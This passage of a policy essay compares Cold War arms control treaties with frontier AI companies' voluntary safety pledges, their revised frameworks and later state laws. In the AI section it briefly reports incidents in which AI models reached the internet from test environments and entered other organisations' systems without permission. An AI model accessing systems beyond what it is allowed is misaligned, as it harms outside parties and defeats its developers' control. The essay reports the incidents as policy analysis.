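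All these treaties relied on the definition of an ICBM. In 1972 the negotiators defined it as a land-based missile that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. SALT II put that distance at 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty used the same figure as its upper limit, so that there would be no gap in range between the missiles it banned and the ones START would cover. SALT had not covered the Soviet SS-20 because its range was too short, but the INF Treaty eliminated it.

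The rules on verification became more demanding with each treaty. In 1972 each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensors, and not to hide weapons from them deliberately. SALT II also forbade encrypting the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, if that would impede checks on the treaty. The two governments then argued about which measurements this covered. START I banned nearly all encryption of these measurements and made each country hand over recordings of them. The INF Treaty required each country, up to six times a year at the other's request, to open the roofs of the sheds at a base for certain mobile missiles and leave the missiles in the open for twelve hours.

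SALT II's counting rules gave START I a way to measure cuts in warheads. SALT II recorded the most warheads the Soviets had tested on each type of MIRVed ICBM: four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. START I used the same numbers to count the warheads on those missiles. It limited warheads on heavy ICBMs to 1,540, half of the 3,080 on the 308 SS-18s that Jake Garn had complained about in 1979. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors could check.

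The ABM Treaty's commission for discussing suspected violations had successors under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. In 1974 the commission agreed on procedures for dismantling old launchers in a way that the other side could observe. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Defence Secretary, thought the commission useless and complained that it buried Soviet violations instead of resolving them. The Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports his view, since the Soviets took six years after its discovery to admit that it was illegal. The commission let the two governments raise complaints privately but gave them no way to settle them.

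These provisions show that SALT influenced the text of the later treaties, but not that the treaties depended on it, because competent negotiators could presumably have written new definitions in the 1980s. The incrementalist's best reply is that there was little time to do so. START I took nine years to negotiate even with SALT's vocabulary, and Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, only 19 days before hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. A longer negotiation could easily have outlasted his presidency. But Boris Yeltsin signed START II with Bush in January 1993, so Russia would probably have accepted a treaty similar to START I a little later.

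### Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War

The rival explanation is that a change in Soviet policy caused the cuts. The same definitions and many of the same experts were available in 1982 and 1983, when the two countries were negotiating over both intermediate-range and strategic missiles. Those talks produced no agreement, and the Soviets walked out late in 1983. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and signed the INF Treaty less than three years later. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he understood that the Soviet build-up was bankrupting the economy and making enemies abroad, and saw arms control as one way to reduce the burden.

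The history of the American INF proposal also supports this explanation. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, cites the proposal to eliminate the missiles as an example of hawkish officials appearing to pursue arms control so that Congress would pay for weapons. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to make the offer in November 1981. Six years later the Soviets surprised Washington by accepting it.

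Gorbachev also agreed to inspections that SALT had never included. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit missile bases and keep a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country. These inspections did not grow naturally out of SALT's rules on satellite monitoring. Moscow had refused to admit inspectors for decades, and Washington had sometimes counted on that refusal.

Some of the largest cuts came from announcements by each country rather than from a treaty. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) found that the number of non-strategic warheads had fallen much more sharply than the number of strategic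 ones. Kristensen and Norris (2013) pointed out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements had traditionally ignored non-strategic warheads and those in storage. The agreements had also not required either country to destroy warheads. If treaties had been the main cause of the cuts, the weapons they covered should have fallen fastest.

Thomas Schelling would have called the promises of 1991 arms control, because each government's restraint depended on the other's. But the promises had no system of verification, and the results have been uneven. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had about 1,794 non-strategic warheads in March 2026. The United States has about 100 tactical bombs deployed in Europe and some more in storage. The two countries' deployed strategic forces, which the treaties did limit,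 are close to equal.

START I also helped with an unforeseen problem, the removal of strategic weapons left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan when the Soviet Union broke up. In May 1992 the three states agreed to take on START I's obligations and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Russia refused to bring START I into force until Ukraine had joined the NPT. Ukraine joined on 5 December 1994, and START I came into force that day. The bargain also included American money and security assurances, but START I gave the four governments an agreed schedule and procedures for removing the weapons.

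The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that real arms control seemed to become possible only when it was no longer necessary, but it rejects the idea that the treaties were redundant. Perkovich answers the same complaint by arguing that arms control and political relations improve together. The INF Treaty fits his account fairly well, because Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors gave American sceptics a reason to believe that Soviet policy had changed. SALT fits it less well, because US-Soviet relations deteriorated from the mid-1970s while the negotiations continued.

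### Warhead totals since 1970

The table gives the number of warheads in each country's military stockpile, including those in storage. The American figures to 1991 are official, from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) and an earlier NNSA release of the same title (2021). The American figure for 2026 is an estimate from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

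All the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates. The 1970 and 1980 figures come from *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, and the 1986 figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment. The 1991 figure is based on an assumed steady decline from an estimated 37,000 in 1990 to an estimated 27,000 in 1995.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
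| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | Over 40,700 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | About 35,000 |
| 2026 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |

Each country also has over 1,000 retired warheads waiting to be taken apart. The older Soviet estimates may include retired warheads, which would slightly exaggerate the later decline.

Governments and advocates often credit treaties for the decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) says treaties allowed the two countries to make enormous reductions. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes that officials often attribute the decline to current or recent agreements, although most of it happened in the 1990s.

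The American arsenal shrank and the Soviet one grew after SALT began, but the timing alone does not show that SALT caused either change. The American total had been falling since 1967, two years before the talks opened, and the mix of weapons was changing too. *Number of Nuclear Warheads* quotes figures for 1969 from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that tracked nuclear forces: 9,147 American strategic warheads and 17,386 non-strategic ones. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 15,530 strategic warheads and 9,569 non-strategic ones for 1977. Strategic warheads, the kind SALT was about, had increased by 70 per cent while the total fell by 5 per cent.

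The official American stockpile figures fit the dates of the reduction treaties no better. The stockpile fell by 46 per cent between 1990 and 1993, before START I was in force, but by only 4 per cent from 1994 to 2001, while the two countries carried out START I's reductions. It then fell by 43 per cent between 2003 and 2007, when no treaty required the United States to remove warheads from its stockpile.

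START I still had an effect, but the stockpile figures do not show it because the treaty limited deployed strategic forces. Under its counting rules, the number of US strategic warheads fell from 10,563 in 1990 to 5,949 at the end of 2001. Many of the warheads removed from missiles went into storage and remained part of the stockpile. Whether the treaty appears to have worked therefore depends partly on whether one counts deployed warheads or the whole stockpile.

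Even perfect figures would not establish what caused the cuts. Better relations could have led to both treaties and cuts, and governments may sign a treaty because they have already decided to cut. The earlier formula for restraint requires an estimate of what each country would have built without the agreement, which actual totals cannot provide. Comparing tactical and strategic weapons is more useful because treaties covered some of these weapons and left out others over the same years. This comparison suggests that the political change of 1989 to 1991 was the main reason for the size of the cuts, and that the treaties mainly made some of them orderly and easier to check.

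### Trachtenberg's case that arms control underperformed

David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, argues in *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) that several treaties fell short of what their supporters had promised, and that some made it easier for Moscow to deploy the weapons they were supposed to prevent. He points out that Soviet strategic weapons rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. American officials had expected limits on missile defences to remove the Soviet reason for such a build-up.

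He is also unimpressed by START I, and quotes a Congressional Budget Office report which found that its reductions would be about half the 50 per cent cuts that Reagan and Gorbachev had envisioned at Reykjavik. The reductions would return both arsenals to the levels of 1982, when the talks began, and both countries could keep modernising. He objects to New START because its equal limits allowed Russia to build up while the United States had to reduce. Barack Obama had said New START would set the stage for further cuts, but none followed.

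Trachtenberg is largely right that SALT did not deliver what its supporters promised. It did not slow the growth in warheads as they had hoped. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which is friendlier to arms control, agrees that SALT did not even slow the arms race. That judgment is slightly too harsh, since the Soviets stopped adding MIRVed ICBMs just below the SALT II limit.

His conclusions about causes are weaker. He infers from the growth of Soviet forces after 1972 that the agreements failed to moderate them, but the Soviets might have built even more without the agreements. Supporters make the same mistake when they credit treaties with every later reduction. He also writes that Russia did not follow the American path after the Cold War, but estimates put Russia's stockpile 88 per cent below the Soviet total of 1990, while the American stockpile has fallen by 83 per cent. He lists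 Russia's use of force to change borders among the signs that arms control has not produced stability. Limits on missiles could hardly have prevented that, although officials who said treaties would improve relations invited the criticism.

### What general studies can show about SALT

Political scientists have also looked beyond one pair of countries to answer the question. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* in reply to scholars, among them Abram Chayes, who had observed that governments keep most of their treaty obligations and concluded that punishing violators mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought governments might be complying because their treaties required so little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done, which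 is the restraint, *R*, in the earlier formula.

They argued that a deeper agreement gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. An invented case shows why. Two countries each agree to cut *d* weapons. Each year a country gains *d* from its rival's cut and loses *d*²/1,000 from its own. A cheater keeps its weapons and avoids that loss for *m* years before the rival notices. The rival then suspends the agreement for *n* years, and the cheater loses its net benefit. Cheating does not pay if

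*m* × *d*²/1,000 ≤ *n* × (*d* − *d*²/1,000), which means *d* ≤ 1,000 × *n*/(*m* + *n*).

Both countries would benefit most from a cut of 500. If cheating goes undetected for three years and the suspension lasts one year, they can sustain a cut of only 250. They can reach 500 by lengthening the suspension to three years or by learning to detect cheating within one year.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom supported their argument with a formal model and cases, many of them from trade and environmental regulation. They did not estimate how much SALT changed what the two countries would have done without it. But their argument implies that good compliance with SALT is poor evidence of its success, since the United States could comply with most of the limits without changing its plans. The agreements that required more also had more serious violations. The Soviets built a radar that violated the ABM Treaty,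 and Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but a handful of treaties is too few to establish a pattern.

The invented case also partly supports incrementalists. Faster detection makes deeper cuts possible, so SALT's rules on satellites could have helped later negotiators even if they didn't prevent any weapons in the 1970s.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether the NPT prevented its members from seeking nuclear weapons or merely attracted governments that did not want them. They estimated each government's general inclination to join treaties from its record on many others, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar inclinations. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

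This study is better evidence of a treaty's effect than a graph of warheads, because it has a comparison group. But a government's attitude to treaties in general may not reveal what it privately thought about the bomb, and American pressure may have persuaded some countries both to join the treaty and to forgo the bomb. The study can refute the claim that arms control never changes behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about SALT, which had only two parties and let both keep their weapons.

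*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that monitoring problems explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though they could save money by building less. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but the same openness may show an enemy where a country is weak or what to attack. Often, any inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman developed a formal model and applied it to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Those cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in two centuries.

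Their theory explains why SALT counted silos instead of warheads. Counting warheads would have meant admitting inspectors to missile bases, while silos could be counted without any new openness. The theory also helps explain Gorbachev's role, because a leader who fears attack less can risk revealing more. But it does not explain the failure to ban MIRV tests in 1969, since Nixon opposed a ban that most government experts thought they could monitor from a distance.

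### Ten months without New START

New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 provides another test. If its ceilings kept Russia and the United States from deploying as many weapons as they wanted, their arsenals should grow once the ceilings are gone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed delivery vehicles. In September 2022, the last time it released figures, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 delivery vehicles. The United States declared 1,419 on 662 in March 2023. Russia was one warhead below the warhead limit but 160 below the delivery vehicle limit, so probably only the warhead limit restrained it.

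New START had stopped working properly before it expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and both countries then stopped publishing data. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2024 but had not engaged in any large-scale activity above it.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Accounts of the American reply differ. Kristensen and colleagues write that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the offer and called New START a bad deal, while the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis says Washington never formally answered. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Donald Trump as wanting a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. The two governments' supporters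 also disagree about who ended the restraint. The institute quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that people who blamed the United States for a new arms race were ignoring Russia's conduct since 2023.

The United States and Russia had reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Within days, however, the United States said it was considering a larger arsenal, Semafor reported in *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Russia said it would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did.

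Talks made little progress after that. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty had expired because the United States wanted to be free to add weapons (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026)). When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)).

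Russia and the United States could both add warheads without building new missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads. Arming the bombers would take hours or days and loading the submarines could take months, but changing the warheads on all the ICBMs could take several years. The United States could load several hundred warheads.

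Estimates published in the first half of 2026 showed little sign of this. Russia had an estimated 1,796 or so deployed strategic warheads in March, compared with 1,718 the year before. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because they include bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes much of the recent rise in its estimates to a reassessment of Russian forces, so the rise is weak evidence that Russia had started loading more warheads. Even the latest of these estimates describe forces only weeks after the treaty expired, and analysts can no longer check them against official declarations.

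The absence of a rapid build-up fits the view that the ceilings were slack, but it could also be because both countries are having trouble replacing the missiles they already have. Russia successfully tested its new heavy ICBM, the Sarmat, on 12 May, more than eight years behind schedule. The American replacement for Minuteman III is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost.

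The treaty may also have shaped what each country planned to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both governments designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. This is a problem for the formula, which treats a country's planned force as independent of the ceiling. After fifteen years under a limit, military planners may have no programme that exceeds it because the limit shaped their plans, and the limit will then appear not to constrain them.

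Any American build-up will be hard to attribute to New START's expiry alone, because China is expanding its forces, which the treaty never covered. In 2023, while the treaty was still in force, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to deploy more warheads against Russia and China together. At least some American strategists therefore already wanted more than the treaty allowed.

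On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Two days later Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed that each of them pledge to deploy no more than 700 ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. He took the number and the categories from New START. By his count, all three countries are below the limit, so none would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could check the pledge without inspectors.

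The pledge Lewis proposes has the weaknesses that critics found in SALT. He admits the main one, that it would cap launchers but not stop China from catching up in warheads. He defends the pledge as a way to gain time before the three governments commit money to larger forces, since such programmes are hard to stop once started. He estimates that China has about 492 delivery vehicles and would have 642 if it loaded every silo it has built, so the pledge would restrain China only after it had filled its empty silos and deployed another 58 missiles or bombers.

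## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have made pledges much like the one Lewis proposes for missiles and bombers. These are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The criticisms resemble those made of SALT. Critics say the companies promised only what they were already doing, kept competing in areas the promises left out, and gave legislators a reason not to act.

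### Promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, report publicly on new models, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

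The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out, this left out every model then available. The companies meant the commitments to be temporary, lasting "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. No other wording in the three documents could stop a project. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, stressed this clause when she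 announced the pledge, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed a short accord at the White House with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reprints most of its operative text. Each company must "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and appoint a board committee to receive reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer.

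The accord contains no thresholds and no condition for a pause. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

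### Whether any company gave up a plan

Under the test used for SALT, a limit restrains a company only if the company would otherwise have exceeded it. The 2023 commitments fail this test. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and nothing in the document required a company to delay or cancel a model. Some of the promises required extra work, such as developing ways to mark AI-generated images, but that work did not limit what companies could develop.

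The Seoul clause could restrain a company, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Under SALT, neither government could raise a ceiling without the other's consent. A company has to weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of rewriting its framework. Suppose a delay costs $10 million a week, and publicly weakening the framework would cost $50 million in lost trust and departing staff. The company would keep its promise for up to five weeks. If competition raised the cost of delay to $50 million a week, it would do so for only one week.

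AI companies have held models back, but it is hard to attribute this to their pledges. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. This was a commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic wrote in the accompanying safety report that its scaling policy had not required the decision.

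The US government imposed a firmer restraint two months later. Its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively took both off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The clearest case of a company interrupting its own plans is OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI wrote that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that it stopped training because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause began nine days before the accord, which would not have required it. OpenAI was probably also responding to public alarm after a series of incidents.

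### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stronger precautions at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its precautions allowed. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical risk in four areas.

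| Date | Revision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk and reserves the right to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | In July OpenAI releases its first model treated as high-risk in biology |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders | On 22 May Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 |
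| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own | In April Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but it had removed this promise from its policy by the time it released Claude Opus 4. According to Time, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the February 2026 revision by arguing that stopping while competitors continued would help nobody. The new policy allowed for a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought the company was ahead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

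The dates alone don't prove that the companies changed their thresholds so they could release models. In 2023 they knew little about what models would do in 2025, and they had good reason to revise their frameworks as they learned. Some revisions were stricter or more precise. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made self-improving AI a separate risk category. Its 2023 framework already let it release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium, so part of the 2025 change was a change of labels.

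However, if the companies had changed their rules because of what they learned, some rules should have become stricter and others looser, but both companies loosened their conditions for stopping. Anthropic's change to its security standard is especially hard to explain as learning. If the original requirement was a mistake, the company could have corrected it at any time in the previous year and a half, but it changed the requirement eight days before it would have applied to a product.

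The revisions also made the promises more like arms control. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what others did. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had made some of their restraint depend on what their rivals did, as the superpowers had under SALT. But the superpowers had agreed on what each would limit and could check compliance by satellite. The two companies had no such agreement with their rivals, and neither could see inside the other's data centres.

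### Unreleased models and disputed definitions

In the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to publish reports only for "new significant model public releases". This left room to argue about which models were significant and what counted as a release, much as SALT's negotiators had never agreed on what made a missile heavy. When Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, it published no safety report for about three weeks, saying the release was "experimental". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model.

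A company can also use a model for months without releasing it, having it write code, run experiments and help train a successor, and a failure during that work can harm outsiders. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. All of these happened in testing, so a promise to report on public releases would not have covered them.

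Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for government review, has a similar gap. Aides first proposed that companies provide access 90 days before release, but the final order reduced this to 30, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Both periods are counted back from the public release, so a company could use a model internally for half a year before the government saw it. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "unpredictable oversight", according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

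Companies use their best models internally because those models are useful for research, and they would do so without the pledges, so none of this shows that the pledges pushed competition towards internal use. Similarly, the United States would have built MIRVs without SALT. Channelling would be more plausible if review before release became long and burdensome while internal use remained unrestricted, since a company could then gain by postponing a release and continuing to use the model internally. Voluntarily giving the government 30 days' access does not create that incentive.

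The more recent promises have narrowed the gap. The 2026 accord covers training as well as deployment, and its language on hacking plainly responds to the incidents. OpenAI announced in November that it would review a model before moving it from research to staff use. But the accord leaves it to each company's own managers to act on what the controls reveal. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

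Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, had identified the same weakness in outside audits two weeks earlier. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she said that evaluators could not change a company's behaviour unless someone required it to fix the problems they found. She warned that evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" without agreed measurements and a clear division of responsibility. The accord requires an outside assessment, but its published wording does not require the company to disclose the result or hold back a model that fails.

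### Compliance studies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. It does not show that a company left its weights unprotected, and companies have some reason to keep security measures secret. But a promise that nobody can check gives rivals and the public little reassurance, and the researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment.

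*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, examined the frameworks promised at Seoul. It counted 12 companies that had published one, although 20 had signed and the deadline had passed in February. It scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, such as whether the company had stated how much risk it would accept. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

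One of the most common gaps the study found in the companies' published frameworks was a failure to say what level of capability would make a company pause development. The study's standard is demanding because it compares a young industry with fields such as nuclear power and aviation. It also measures written policies, which may be better or worse than actual conduct.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that high compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of restraint if the treaty requires little, and the same limitation applies to both studies. The companies' promises mostly described what a careful company was already doing, so OpenAI's score of 83 per cent reveals little about restraint. The low scores are more informative, because several companies did not show that they had kept even these undemanding promises.

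### The Senate on the day of the accord

The events of 29 September 2026 seem to be an unusually neat illustration of the charge that pledges displace law. While technology executives were visiting the White House to discuss AI, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill mandating review of frontier models. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, which blocked the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms this account.

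Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. The board would have had 15 more days of access before release than under Trump's executive order, and companies could not have refused.

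The sequence of events makes it unlikely that the accord killed the bill. Warner made his request before the White House released the text later that day. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that separate negotiations were making no progress. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked an emergency shutdown bill from the Republican John Kennedy, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry leaders' warnings running into "political intransigence in Washington" at about the same time.

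The procedure also matters because, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) explains, a request for unanimous consent fails if one senator objects. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and Congress seldom creates a major new regulator this way. Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that federal rules had to deal with conflicting state laws, and that Congress should not act hastily. He said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In Roll Call's account, he did not mention the companies' promises.

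The House provides better evidence of displacement. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its "layers of internal and external review". He was using the pledge as a reason to wait. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

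Johnson and Trump had both opposed new regulation before the accord, so it may have given them an argument without changing what they did. The companies' own position was mixed. The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that at the time would have required outside evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None had become law, but efforts to legislate had continued after the accord.

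The companies' 2023 pledges did not prevent stronger rules. The White House presented them as an early step while it moved "urgently on regulatory action", and that October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. The pledges outlasted it only because they depended on the companies alone.

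### Wildeford's case for starting with promises

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, published the best-known defence of voluntary commitments, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, in February 2025, as companies were releasing the frameworks they had promised at Seoul. He compares the commitments to aviation safety practices, which airlines adopted through their own associations before regulators made them compulsory. He argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, especially for poorly studied risks, and that voluntary practice shows what works, which legislators can then require of everyone.

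He also thinks promises can gain legal force without new legislation. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often considers what similar companies do. If most AI developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the test becomes easier to sue. On this view, even an undemanding pledge can help, because it gives courts a standard to apply to companies that never signed it.

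Wildeford also sees limits to voluntary commitments. He gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition. Companies might all be better off if they were all careful, but each gains by moving faster than the careful ones, so promises are hardest to keep when they matter most. He worries that AI is developing too quickly to follow aviation's slow path, and that a first disaster could be too large to learn from. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a beginning and that governments will have to go further.

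Both parts of his account have held up well. A year later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise and gave almost exactly the competitive reason he had feared. But California also made safety frameworks compulsory two years after Anthropic wrote the first one, which is very fast compared with aviation. Incrementalism worked here roughly as its supporters describe, and more directly than it did when SALT led to START, because legislators wrote the companies' own invention into law.

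### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains no such ban. While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not accept this proposal, which would have let companies substitute a voluntary agreement for compliance with state law.

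SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains very large models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which the 2023 pledges left out. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

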